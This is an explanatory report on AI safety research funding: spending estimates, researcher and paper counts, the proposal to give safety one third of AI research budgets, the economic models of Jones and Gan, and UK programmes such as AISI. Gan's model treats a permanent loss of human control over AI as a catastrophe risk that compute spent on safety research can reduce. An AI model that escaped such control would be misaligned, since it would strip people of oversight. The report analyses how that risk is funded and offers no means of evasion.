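The bulletin's $250 million figure for 2026 seems to include the whole resilience programme as AI safety. If the foundation split the $130 million evenly among the four areas, model safety would get about $33 million.

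At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion pledge, and longer if some of the money went to community grants and other work outside the pledge. It may well start spending faster, because it is still hiring. On paper, it can afford the pledge, which is 15% of the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025. Almost all of that $167 billion was in OpenAI shares and rights to shares.

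The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the pledge as part of "preliminary funding" for resilience. It also lists $50 million from OpenAI itself for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute. It calls these investments small compared with the $33.9 billion private investors put into generative AI in 2024 and the $500 billion companies have pledged to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, over four years.

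Without the OpenAI Foundation, the listed commitments come to about $65 million, or 0.2% of the $33.9 billion invested in 2024. The foundation's $25 billion equals 74% of that one year of investment, but it is promised over an unknown number of years. If the foundation spent the money evenly over ten years and gave half to resilience, that half would come to $1.25 billion a year, equal to 3.7% of the 2024 investment or 1% of Stargate's planned annual average.

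### Governments and AI companies

Government totals are hard to compare because many programmes announce one sum for several years. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes about $339 million to eight government programmes, nearly half of it to the UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates worldwide spending in 2025 at $100–200 million, including work on standards, testing and military uses. The UK institute's planned £60 million (about $80 million) a year suggests that the range is at least plausible.

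The genealogy also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is doubtful, at least for 2025 and 2026. Its annual series for Open Philanthropy stops in 2024. The individual grants it records from all types of funder for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving reports committing in 2025 alone.

EA Crux Project, an online wiki, estimates the internal safety spending of leading AI companies at $400–700 million in 2025. This figure deserves little confidence because the same table puts all philanthropic spending at $150–250 million, well below what Coefficient Giving alone reports. Companies rarely publish the safety budgets that outsiders would need to check the range.

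The company figure also depends on what counts as safety. EA Crux Project includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF, but companies now use it as a standard step in making commercial chatbots. If a company counts every engineer who works on that step, it can report a large safety budget while doing little research beyond what its product needs.

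Some large announcements are not research funding. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, but it is providing this as subsidised access to its own tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. This may protect water utilities and local banks, and may also win OpenAI customers. The 20% of extra compute that OpenAI attributes to safety monitoring is also mostly an operating cost rather than research funding.

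Companies give outside researchers much less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, set up in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI offered $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, to 14 policy projects. The projects were chosen from more than 400 proposals, and only some of them concern safety.

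The table combines the annual estimates. The 2026 figures for governments and companies simply extend EA Crux Project's growth rates for another year.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | About $500 million | About $1.8 billion | Grants and multi-year commitments, with some double counting |
| Governments | $100–200 million | $150–400 million | Standards, testing and some military work |
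| AI companies, internally | $400–700 million | $560 million to $1.05 billion | Research, RLHF and red-teaming |
| Total | $1.0–1.4 billion | $2.5–3.3 billion | |

The total excludes investment in start-ups that sell safety and security products. The genealogy counts about $268 million of it across five companies and keeps it separate from grants because investors expect a return.

### How many people work on it

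*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people working full time did technical AI safety work in 2025, and about 500 did non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The count covers organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) or contribute significantly to it, so it leaves out most researchers who study discrimination or privacy.

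The estimate is probably too low even for the people it aims to cover. One reader objected that it omitted dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work, and the author replied that they had not come up in the search. Academics are especially easy to miss, because a professor with two safety students may work in a department that nobody would call a safety organisation.

Roytburg and Miller count 4,564 authors with at least two safety or ethics papers, about four times the full-time count. Their collection spans several years and counts someone who contributed to two papers the same as someone who works on nothing else. For a funder, the full-time count is more useful for estimating how many people could lead a new project, and the author count for estimating how many might move into the field.

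Dividing the 2025 total of $1.0–1.4 billion by 1,100 people gives about $0.9–1.3 million each, far more than most researchers cost even with generous overheads. Part of the money went on computing power and training programmes, and part was for later years. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the headcount misses many people, that the spending total includes much that is not research, or both.

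### How many papers, and what share

*A genealogy of AI safety* counts papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It uses one search that combines many safety terms and counts each matching paper once.

| Year | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 |
| 2022 | 427 |
| 2023 | 890 |
| 2024 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 3,813 |

A keyword search can give the wrong count. The word "interpretability" picked up so much ordinary machine learning work that the genealogy had to replace it with narrower terms. A search could also miss a paper about whether models deceive their users if the paper never mentions safety. And if researchers search for each topic separately and add up the results, they count a paper on red-teaming models trained with RLHF twice.

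Sorting papers by where they appear avoids some of these problems, but it excludes safety papers at general conferences. People or language models can instead read and judge each paper, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's model did to score engagement between the fields. That handles unusual wording better, but it costs more and still needs a definition of safety, which can change the result a great deal. The genealogy finds 1,777 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2025, equal to 47% of its safety count for that year.

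The 1–3% estimate that Bengio and colleagues cited therefore depends on its definition and is out of date. The genealogy counts safety papers but not all AI papers, so it allows only a rough update of the share. The number of safety papers rose 4.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the total number of AI papers doubled over those two years, a share of 1–3% in 2023 would have become about 2–6%. If the total grew by only 50%, the share would be about 3–9%.

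These updated shares are more likely to be too high than too low. Terms such as "alignment" and "red-teaming" have become fashionable, so some of the growth probably comes from relabelling. The share very likely still rose, because otherwise the number of AI papers would have had to more than quadruple in two years.

The number of papers on a topic is also a poor guide to its funding. The genealogy finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability but 657 papers on it in 2025, and concludes that scientific attention far exceeds funding. The real gap is probably much smaller, because grants to a laboratory's general budget can pay for interpretability without naming it, and companies such as Anthropic pay their own interpretability researchers.

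### A share of what?

The same safety budget can look generous or negligible depending on what it is compared with. The table uses the $500 million from philanthropic funders in 2025 as the safety budget. The $5 billion for academic grants is hypothetical, and the other amounts come from different years.

| Compared with | Amount | $500 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI grants (hypothetical) | $5 billion | 10% |
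| Private investment in generative AI, 2024 | $33.9 billion | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's projected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | 1.1% |
| Stargate's planned annual average | $125 billion | 0.4% |

The OpenAI figure comes from a report by *The Information*, cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its income. It is a poor measure of research spending because it includes the cost of running models for customers and leaves out research funded by revenue, but it gives some idea of the scale of a single developer.

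Academic grants are the right comparison for a research council deciding how to divide its own budget. To compare safety with capability research, we would want company research budgets, including spending on researchers' computing power. Data-centre investment is less suitable for either purpose, since much of it pays for buildings and chips that will serve customers for years. Data-centre investment is more relevant if the harm from AI grows with how widely people use it.

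If the capability total includes company salaries and chips, the safety total should too. The $500 million figure for philanthropic funding leaves out nearly all of the companies' own safety work, so it understates safety's share of company research.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* attributes a widely repeated ratio of 10,000 to 1 between capability and safety investment to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The page also compares more than $100 billion of company spending on artificial general intelligence with about $10 million of public-sector safety research, which gives the same ratio. That comparison inflates the ratio because it leaves out donors and the companies' own safety teams. Replacing the $10 million with $500 million of philanthropic money gives 200 to 1, and using the full $1.0–1.4 billion for 2025 gives between about 70 and 100 to 1.

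### Is the field growing?

The field is growing in money, people and papers. The long-run growth rate of funding is uncertain because the early figures disagree. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, whereas the genealogy finds $43.2 million from Open Philanthropy alone that year, including a single $30 million grant for OpenAI's general support. The rise to $500 million in 2025 is about 65% a year from the lower figure and about 36% a year from the higher one.

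Funding has grown faster recently. Coefficient Giving's safety commitments doubled in 2025, while its giving to all causes rose by a little over half. If the 2026 forecasts are right, philanthropic funding for safety will more than triple in a year.

The number of people has grown more slowly. The field growth analysis estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents in 2022, so the total rose by about 40% a year to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that research will grow more slowly than funding. Some of the extra money will go on higher salaries and computing power, which Coefficient Giving is encouraging.

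Safety research has very likely grown as a share of AI papers, but its share of the money is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in AI training was tripling each year. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew more slowly than that in 2025, at 2.1-fold, but would roughly match that rate in 2026 if they reached just over $1 billion. Philanthropic funding as a whole would grow slightly faster than that rate in 2026.

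On the rough totals above, though, safety money from all sources grows about 2.4-fold in 2026. Safety's share of AI research money would rise only if spending on capability research grew by less than that. The 2026 total also includes multi-year grants, so actual spending is growing more slowly than the totals suggest. The company figures are too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence whether safety's share is rising or falling.

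## How large a share has been proposed, and can the right share be calculated?

The best-known proposal is for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. The figure has no published calculation behind it. Two economists have since modelled how much to spend on reducing AI risk and who should give up resources for it. Their answers are shares of national income and of computing power, which don't translate directly into a share of R&D budgets.

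### One third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues released their proposal as a preprint in October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and published the final version in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted the money spent on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They described the one-third share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

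That comparison is puzzling, because a company that gives 30 of its R&D budget of 90 to safety and the other 60 to capability research still spends twice as much on capability. The two amounts are equal only if 30 of that 60 goes to something else, such as turning models into products. A funder could therefore take the proposal to mean that safety research should get half as much as capability research, or the same amount.

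Bengio and colleagues wanted a large share mainly because they thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also argued that simply training bigger models with more computing power will not solve safety problems, though it often solves capability problems. Few researchers had worked on many of the safety problems, so more effort might bring progress, but Bengio and colleagues admitted that technical work might not solve the problems in time.

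These are good reasons to give the field much more funding than it had been getting, but they support a fifth or a half about as well as a third. Deriving a particular share would require an estimate of how much risk each extra unit of research removes, which the authors did not offer. The number is best understood as a statement that safety should rank alongside capability as a main purpose of AI research.

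Raising the share to one third would still be a very large change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week of 2026. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for safety and 94 for capability. If the total stays at 100, reaching one third means cutting capability research by 29%, to 67. If the company keeps capability research at 94, it must raise safety to 47, which takes 41 more units of compute. Both plans satisfy the proposal, but only the first slows the development of more capable systems.

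### Other proposed shares, and the response

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, adopted the same figure. Participants in the first dialogue, at Ditchley Park, asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

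The Beijing dialogue's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) repeated the call. Six months later, the Venice dialogue's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a series of global funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. It gave no number, but proposed that the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI R&D spending.

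| Proposal or pledge | Who would pay | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023–24 | Major technology companies and public funders | At least one third, for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budget |
| Ditchley Park dialogue, October 2023 | Leading developers | At least one third, for safety | AI R&D |
| Ditchley Park dialogue, October 2023 | Government agencies | At least the same proportion, for safety and governance | AI R&D (implied) |
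| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Developers and government funders | At least one third, for safety | AI R&D budget |
| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | States, philanthropists and companies | "A significant fraction", for safety and verification | Global AI R&D spending |
| OpenAI's pledge, July 2023 | OpenAI | 20%, for alignment | Compute secured by that date |

The proposals cover different kinds of research. A study of discrimination in hiring software would clearly count towards the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked for, but a developer following the Beijing statement could classify it as ethics and leave it out.

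The repetition of one third is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the same people were behind several of these proposals. Six of the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park also co-wrote the *Science* paper, and four of those six had convened the meeting. One news article, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *The actual statement*, gave the Ditchley Park figure as 30% rather than one third.

The recorded responses mostly concern other parts of these proposals. The preprint also called for companies to be liable for foreseeable harm, and Mukherjee, who covered it for Reuters, reported that some companies objected to compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the preprint, replied that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. After the Beijing dialogue, senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the statement, according to the organisers'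 announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The statement mainly concerned things AI systems should never do, so the officials' enthusiasm may not have extended to the spending share.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, accepting internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord does not commit them to any amount of compute for safety research.

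### Jones's model: what reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what people would pay to avoid the danger. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) by limiting economic activity. If advanced AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up.

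His main calculation uses the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). That is about 6% of GDP a year if spread over 20 years, or about 12% if spread over ten. These figures are upper limits, because they are what people would pay to remove the whole risk with certainty. They count only people who are already alive.

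The next step is to ask how much risk the money would remove. Jones assumes that some of the risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and that spending reduces the rest with diminishing returns. His assumption amounts to

remaining risk = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^*n*

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *n* is total spending measured in years of GDP. The last term, ξ, is the effectiveness of spending: the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, and assumes that the danger arrives in ten years. He then looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar of safety is worth exactly the dollar of consumption it displaces.

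With these values, the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 1.58 times annual GDP over ten years. Spending can reduce only half of the 1% risk. That half falls from 0.5% to 0.5% × 0.5^1.58, or about 0.17%, so the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones varied one assumption at a time and found that the best share of GDP to spend ranged from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if the lives of one future generation also count. He also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small and hard to reduce.

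### A problem with Jones's numbers

The baseline answer of 15.8% of GDP a year conflicts with the value of life that Jones starts from. At that value, removing all the removable risk would be worth $50,000 a person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years, and removing only part of it would be worth less. Each person in the example would pay about $134,000 over the decade for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

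The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts spending in ten-year periods. It values the rest of an average person's life, from the end of the first period, at about 120 times one year's consumption, but then treats that figure as 120 times ten years' consumption. This makes a life look ten times as valuable as Jones intended.

The error is easy to correct because the model multiplies the value of life by the size of the risk. Making life a tenth as valuable has the same effect as making the risk a tenth as large, so Jones's answer for a 1% risk is really the answer for a 10% risk. The table uses consistent units and keeps his other baseline assumptions.

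| Risk if nobody spends anything | Whose lives count | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | People alive now | 0 |
| 1% | People alive now and one future generation | 2.7 |
| 5% | People alive now | 8.3 |
| 10% | People alive now | 15.8 |

With this correction, the answer depends on the size of the risk. If only living people count, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and a risk of about 2.6% justifies spending 1% of GDP a year. Most of Jones's simulations assumed lower risks than that, so the optimal spending in most of them would probably now be zero. But Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. For anyone who accepts those estimates, his conclusion that society should spend far more still holds.

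The effectiveness of spending matters almost as much and has even less evidence behind it. Nobody has observed how spending a year of GDP would affect the risk from AI, so the model's figure of one half is a guess. The value of life is the best-supported number in the model, because governments already use it to set road safety and pollution rules.

The result is also hard to apply to a research budget. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, at least 200 times the rough worldwide total for AI safety in 2025. Research could not absorb that much money soon, and Jones does not say that it should. His "mitigation" could include defences against engineered viruses, which are among the dangers he describes, as well as secure data centres or the cost of slowing AI development. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, but leaves the question open. Jones told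 Gilson (2026), for an article published by Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

### Gan's model: who should give up computing power

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a regulator wants more safety research and asks where the computing power for it should come from. Gan's November 2026 working paper follows one AI company through an 18-month "takeoff period", during which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

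The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which becomes more likely as the systems become more capable. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, equal to about two months of average service. No new capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

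The company can take compute for safety from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' current share and gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs compute for capability research and may be able to give that compute to customers.

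The better source of extra safety compute therefore depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. Gan finds that the break-even point is customers having 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. If they could use all the compute that capability research gives up, they would have 95%. Finishing on time would then be very valuable to them, and they should supply the extra safety compute. If they could use none of it, they would stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute too. The 63.5% is the share customers would receive afterwards, not a recommended share for safety.

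Within the regulator's limits, customers can give up enough compute to raise safety's share from 5% to a constant 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 58%. Concentrating safety research early lowers the probability further, to 51%, with the same loss to customers. This plan starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and cuts that share in steps until it is back to 5% halfway to the most capable systems. Customers lose little from early safety research because the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that stage, and the results of that research reduce nearly all of the danger still to come. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

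These percentages are calculated from assumed risks and are not estimates of what would happen. The 75% and the judgement that stricter safety rules would lower it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and cannot be used to test whether it does. The early-safety plan would leave the probability at 58% if the pause lowered it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

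### The right share in Gan's model

Gan leaves the regulator to choose a limit on how much service customers give up, and the safety share follows from that limit. Gan does not calculate what the limit should be. In the table, capability research stays at 50% throughout, and all the extra safety compute comes from customers. The shares in the second and third columns are constant over the takeoff period. The last column shows the result when customers lose the same amount of service but safety research comes early.

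| Service customers give up | Customers' share | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe | With safety research early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 35% | 15% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 19% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 4% | 46% | 31% | 30% |

Each increase lowers the risk, but by less for each extra unit of service lost. The model doesn't identify where the regulator should stop. Finding that point would require putting a price on catastrophe, as Jones does, and weighing it against the lost service.

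Gan's framework can at least show how the one-third proposal would affect customers and capability research. Safety makes up a third of R&D when it gets half as much compute as capability research. If capability research keeps its 50% of compute, safety needs 25%, which leaves 25% for customers. By Gan's formula, they would lose about a quarter of their service during the takeoff period, more than twice the 11.5% limit. If customers keep their 45% instead, R&D has 55% to divide, so safety gets about 18% and capability research about 37%. The takeoff period would then last about 1.8 months longer, well within the 12-month limit on delay, so one third looks demanding but possible for a company in this position.

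Who should supply the extra compute depends heavily on how customers value extra service, so a figure like 63.5% is less stable than it looks. Gan assumes that four times as much compute is worth twice as much to customers. If the value levels off faster, so that it takes 16 times as much compute to double it, the break-even point rises above 100%, and capability research should contribute no matter how much customers could use later. If the value levels off more slowly, the break-even point can fall to 43%, and customers should supply all of the extra compute in both of Gan's cases.

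It also depends on how the company uses its compute now. The larger the share that goes to capability research, the less delay a cut of one percentage point causes. Once that share exceeds about 64%, capability research is the better place to take compute from, even if customers could use all the freed compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that on those accounts Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing its capability work. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so the capability share may be below 64%.

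### If safety research also advances capability

Some safety research, such as the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes AI systems more useful as well as safer. If much ring-fenced research has this effect, the funding could bring forward the danger it is meant to reduce.

Jones's model leaves out this effect because it takes AI progress as given. The closest equivalent in the model is less effective spending. When Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, his baseline answer fell from 15.8% to 7.2% of GDP. Those figures contain the unit error, but the direction of the change is right. If the work added more risk than it removed, the best amount to spend on it would be zero.

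In one exercise, Gan considers a regulator who must fix constant compute shares before learning how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities for how it works. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, fixing the shares in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with the best constant shares Gan tested for each case.

The regulator's choice falls much further short of the best one when safety work advances capability. With the 11.5% limit on lost service, the gap can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute. Capability research loses less time than expected in these cases, so customers lose less service, and a regulator who had known this could have put more compute into safety without breaking the limit.

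In Gan's model, the spillover from safety research to capability can be a reason for a larger safety share, because it makes safety research cheaper for customers. But the chosen shares leave the probability of catastrophe at 98% in one of the 13 cases, where safety work advances capability, does little to reduce danger, and produces knowledge that loses value as models become more capable. A funder would learn more by finding out which projects advance capability than by making small adjustments to the overall percentage.

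### Is any fixed percentage arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that no single percentage suits every organisation at every time. A company that trains the most capable models has far more to investigate than one that sells translation software built on another company's model. The right share also depends on the size of the risk and how quickly research reduces it, and Jones's and Gan's models are both very sensitive to assumptions about these. Even if one third were the right average, Gan's results suggest that keeping the share constant would be wasteful. For the same loss of service, starting with a high share and later reducing it lowered the probability of catastrophe by almost 7 percentage points more than a constant share did.

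The usual reply is that people can monitor a simple rule. If a law told companies to spend whatever best balanced safety against progress, each company could defend almost any budget with its own estimate of the risk. A regulator would have to dispute the estimate before it could dispute the budget. With a one-third rule, the regulator compares two sums of money. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is similarly arbitrary, but drivers know what it is and the police can measure whether they obey it. Fixing shares in advance also does little harm when safety work does not advance capability, which gives some further support to simple rules.

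But a percentage is simple to monitor only if both sums are easy to measure, and currently they are not. Anthropic says that it plans its compute as a single pool rather than by workload, and its 6% figure depends on staff labelling one week's work as well as they could. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety research. OpenAI's 20% pledge showed that a round number offers no protection if its terms are vague.

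A minimum can be useful even if it differs from the ideal share. Suppose informed estimates of the right share for large developers ranged from 10% to 40% of R&D. A minimum of 10% would affect only companies that almost everyone agreed were spending too little. A minimum of one third would require a regulator to overrule many people whose lower estimates were reasonable, and it would tempt companies to relabel other work to make up the difference. The case for some minimum is therefore stronger than the case for one third.

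The minimum could also change as AI develops. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulations that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities, and Gan suggests changing compute shares at such milestones. Gan's results support giving safety its largest share at the start of the takeoff period and then lowering it, rather than raising it as systems become more dangerous, because safety knowledge gained late has little danger left to reduce.

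## How has the United Kingdom funded this research?

The British government has funded AI safety and ethics research through a standing institute, AISI, and a series of fixed-sum programmes. It has not set a minimum percentage of its AI research budget for this work. The two main programmes for ethics and responsible AI total about £40 million, as do AISI's three grant programmes. But AISI also does safety research itself, and has a budget of £60 million a year.

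| Programme | Announced | Sum | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem | 2022 | £8.5 million | Arts and Humanities Research Council, with a programme director |
| Responsible AI UK | 2023 | £31 million | A consortium led by the University of Southampton |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | £8.5 million | AISI, with two public research funders |
| Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5 million | AISI |
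| Alignment Project | 2025 | Over £27 million, partly from companies and donors | AISI, with expert reviewers |
| AISI's own work | 2023 | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | AISI |

None of these has a published ring-fence in the Treasury's sense. Once a grant is signed, its winner has a claim to the money until the project ends, but the funder does not have to support the same subject again.

### Ethics and responsible AI

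In 2022 the Arts and Humanities Research Council set up an £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the social effects of data and AI. The council is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. According to UKRI's *£8.5 million programme to transform AI ethics and regulation*, the partners wanted to go beyond general ethical frameworks and produce recommendations for particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, financial data analysis and medical diagnosis.

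UKRI gave no end date for the programme, which became known as Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). It was still active several years later, in February 2026, when UKRI reported that BRAID fellows were working in government departments and regulators on subjects such as AI regulation and intellectual property. The British Academy was sharing the cost of the fellows. UKRI did not say how much money the programme had left.

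In June 2023, UKRI gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton that does its own research and funds other researchers. This leaves many of the decisions to people who know the field, but it also makes one consortium responsible for most of the dedicated money.

Only part of the £31 million was for research. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* also lists training for the public and industry, guidance for businesses and national discussions about responsible AI among the consortium's tasks. UKRI did not say how much of the money was for research, and gave no end date. The money came from its Technology Missions Fund, which also paid for AI projects on subjects such as carbon capture and biofuel crops.

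In the same package, UKRI gave businesses £2 million for 42 feasibility studies, or about £48,000 per study. The businesses were to develop tools to assess AI systems for fairness, privacy, safety and similar qualities, and successful businesses could share another £19 million. UKRI hoped these tools would speed up the adoption of trusted AI. Some of this work is useful ethics research, but some is ordinary product development that a company might have paid for anyway.

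### UKRI's £1.6 billion AI strategy

UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, more than on any other area. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" among six priorities. The others are technology development, the use of AI in research, skills, innovation for economic growth, and data and infrastructure.

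UKRI did not announce a reserved sum for responsible AI when it launched the strategy. It did announce up to £137 million for scientific discovery using AI, up to £250 million for researchers' cloud computing, and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge. It also promised ethics specialists a recognised career framework, which could make the field more attractive but doesn't pay for any research.

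The strategy is therefore compatible with very different levels of funding. If UKRI divided the £1.6 billion equally among its six priorities, responsible AI would get £267 million, or about £67 million a year, slightly more than AISI's annual budget. If UKRI only repeated its £8.5 million and £31 million programmes, responsible AI would get 2.5% of the total. UKRI could plausibly describe either amount as support for a priority, so researchers can't tell from the strategy how much funding to plan for.

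Part of the £1.6 billion could also change because it pays for work that UKRI does on behalf of DSIT, and the delivery plans for that work were not final at the launch. Ethics researchers can still apply for money outside the strategy, but they have to compete with every other discipline for it. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* puts its total allocation for the four years at £38.6 billion, of which the AI money is about 4%.

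### AISI's own budget

AISI has a more definite allocation than responsible AI, but its budget was not due to grow before autumn 2026. DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025/26, so the planned £60 million a year is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. The department said the money would "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 6% less than the £60 million for 2026/27.

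The budget of every other organisation or programme in the department's published plan changes over those four years, and most grow. UKRI's rises by 8%. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky science, rises by 82%, from £220 million to £400 million. DSIT also promised to look for chances to give ARIA more money, but made no such promise to AISI.

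AISI's £240 million comes from the £2 billion that the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World. The institute gets 12% of the funding for a plan that is mainly about building and using more AI. Up to £500 million went to a new Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies.

AISI chooses its own projects within the remit that ministers give it. Its four-year allocation helps it hire, because scientists can reasonably expect the institute to outlast their first contract. The allocation is less secure within any one year, because DSIT can change it before the year ends.

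ARIA also funds some safety research. Its *Funded projects* describes a programme called Safeguarded AI, which includes teams working on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Parliament created ARIA by statute, so ministers would find it harder to abolish than a directorate of DSIT. But the statute does not protect ARIA's work on AI, and the agency could end Safeguarded AI without a change in the law.

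### The Systemic Safety Grants

AISI began by testing AI models, but its first grants were for broader research. In May 2024 the Conservative technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on institutions, infrastructure and society. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives an example of a suitable project, which would look for ways to stop fake images from spreading on social media rather than ways to stop AI models from making them.

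The fund continued after the change of government that July. Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, opened the first phase in October with £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. AISI ran it with Innovate UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, both part of UKRI. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* says the three bodies would judge proposals by the problems the research could solve and the risks it addressed. They planned to make the first grants in February 2025.

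The government promised the remaining £4.5 million for later phases, but it is unclear whether those phases opened under the same name. In March 2025 AISI launched the £5 million Challenge Fund, again with a limit of £200,000 a project. It may have replaced the later phases or added to them. Either way, researchers who had planned to apply for a second phase faced a call with a different emphasis, because the institute had since changed its name.

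### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing.

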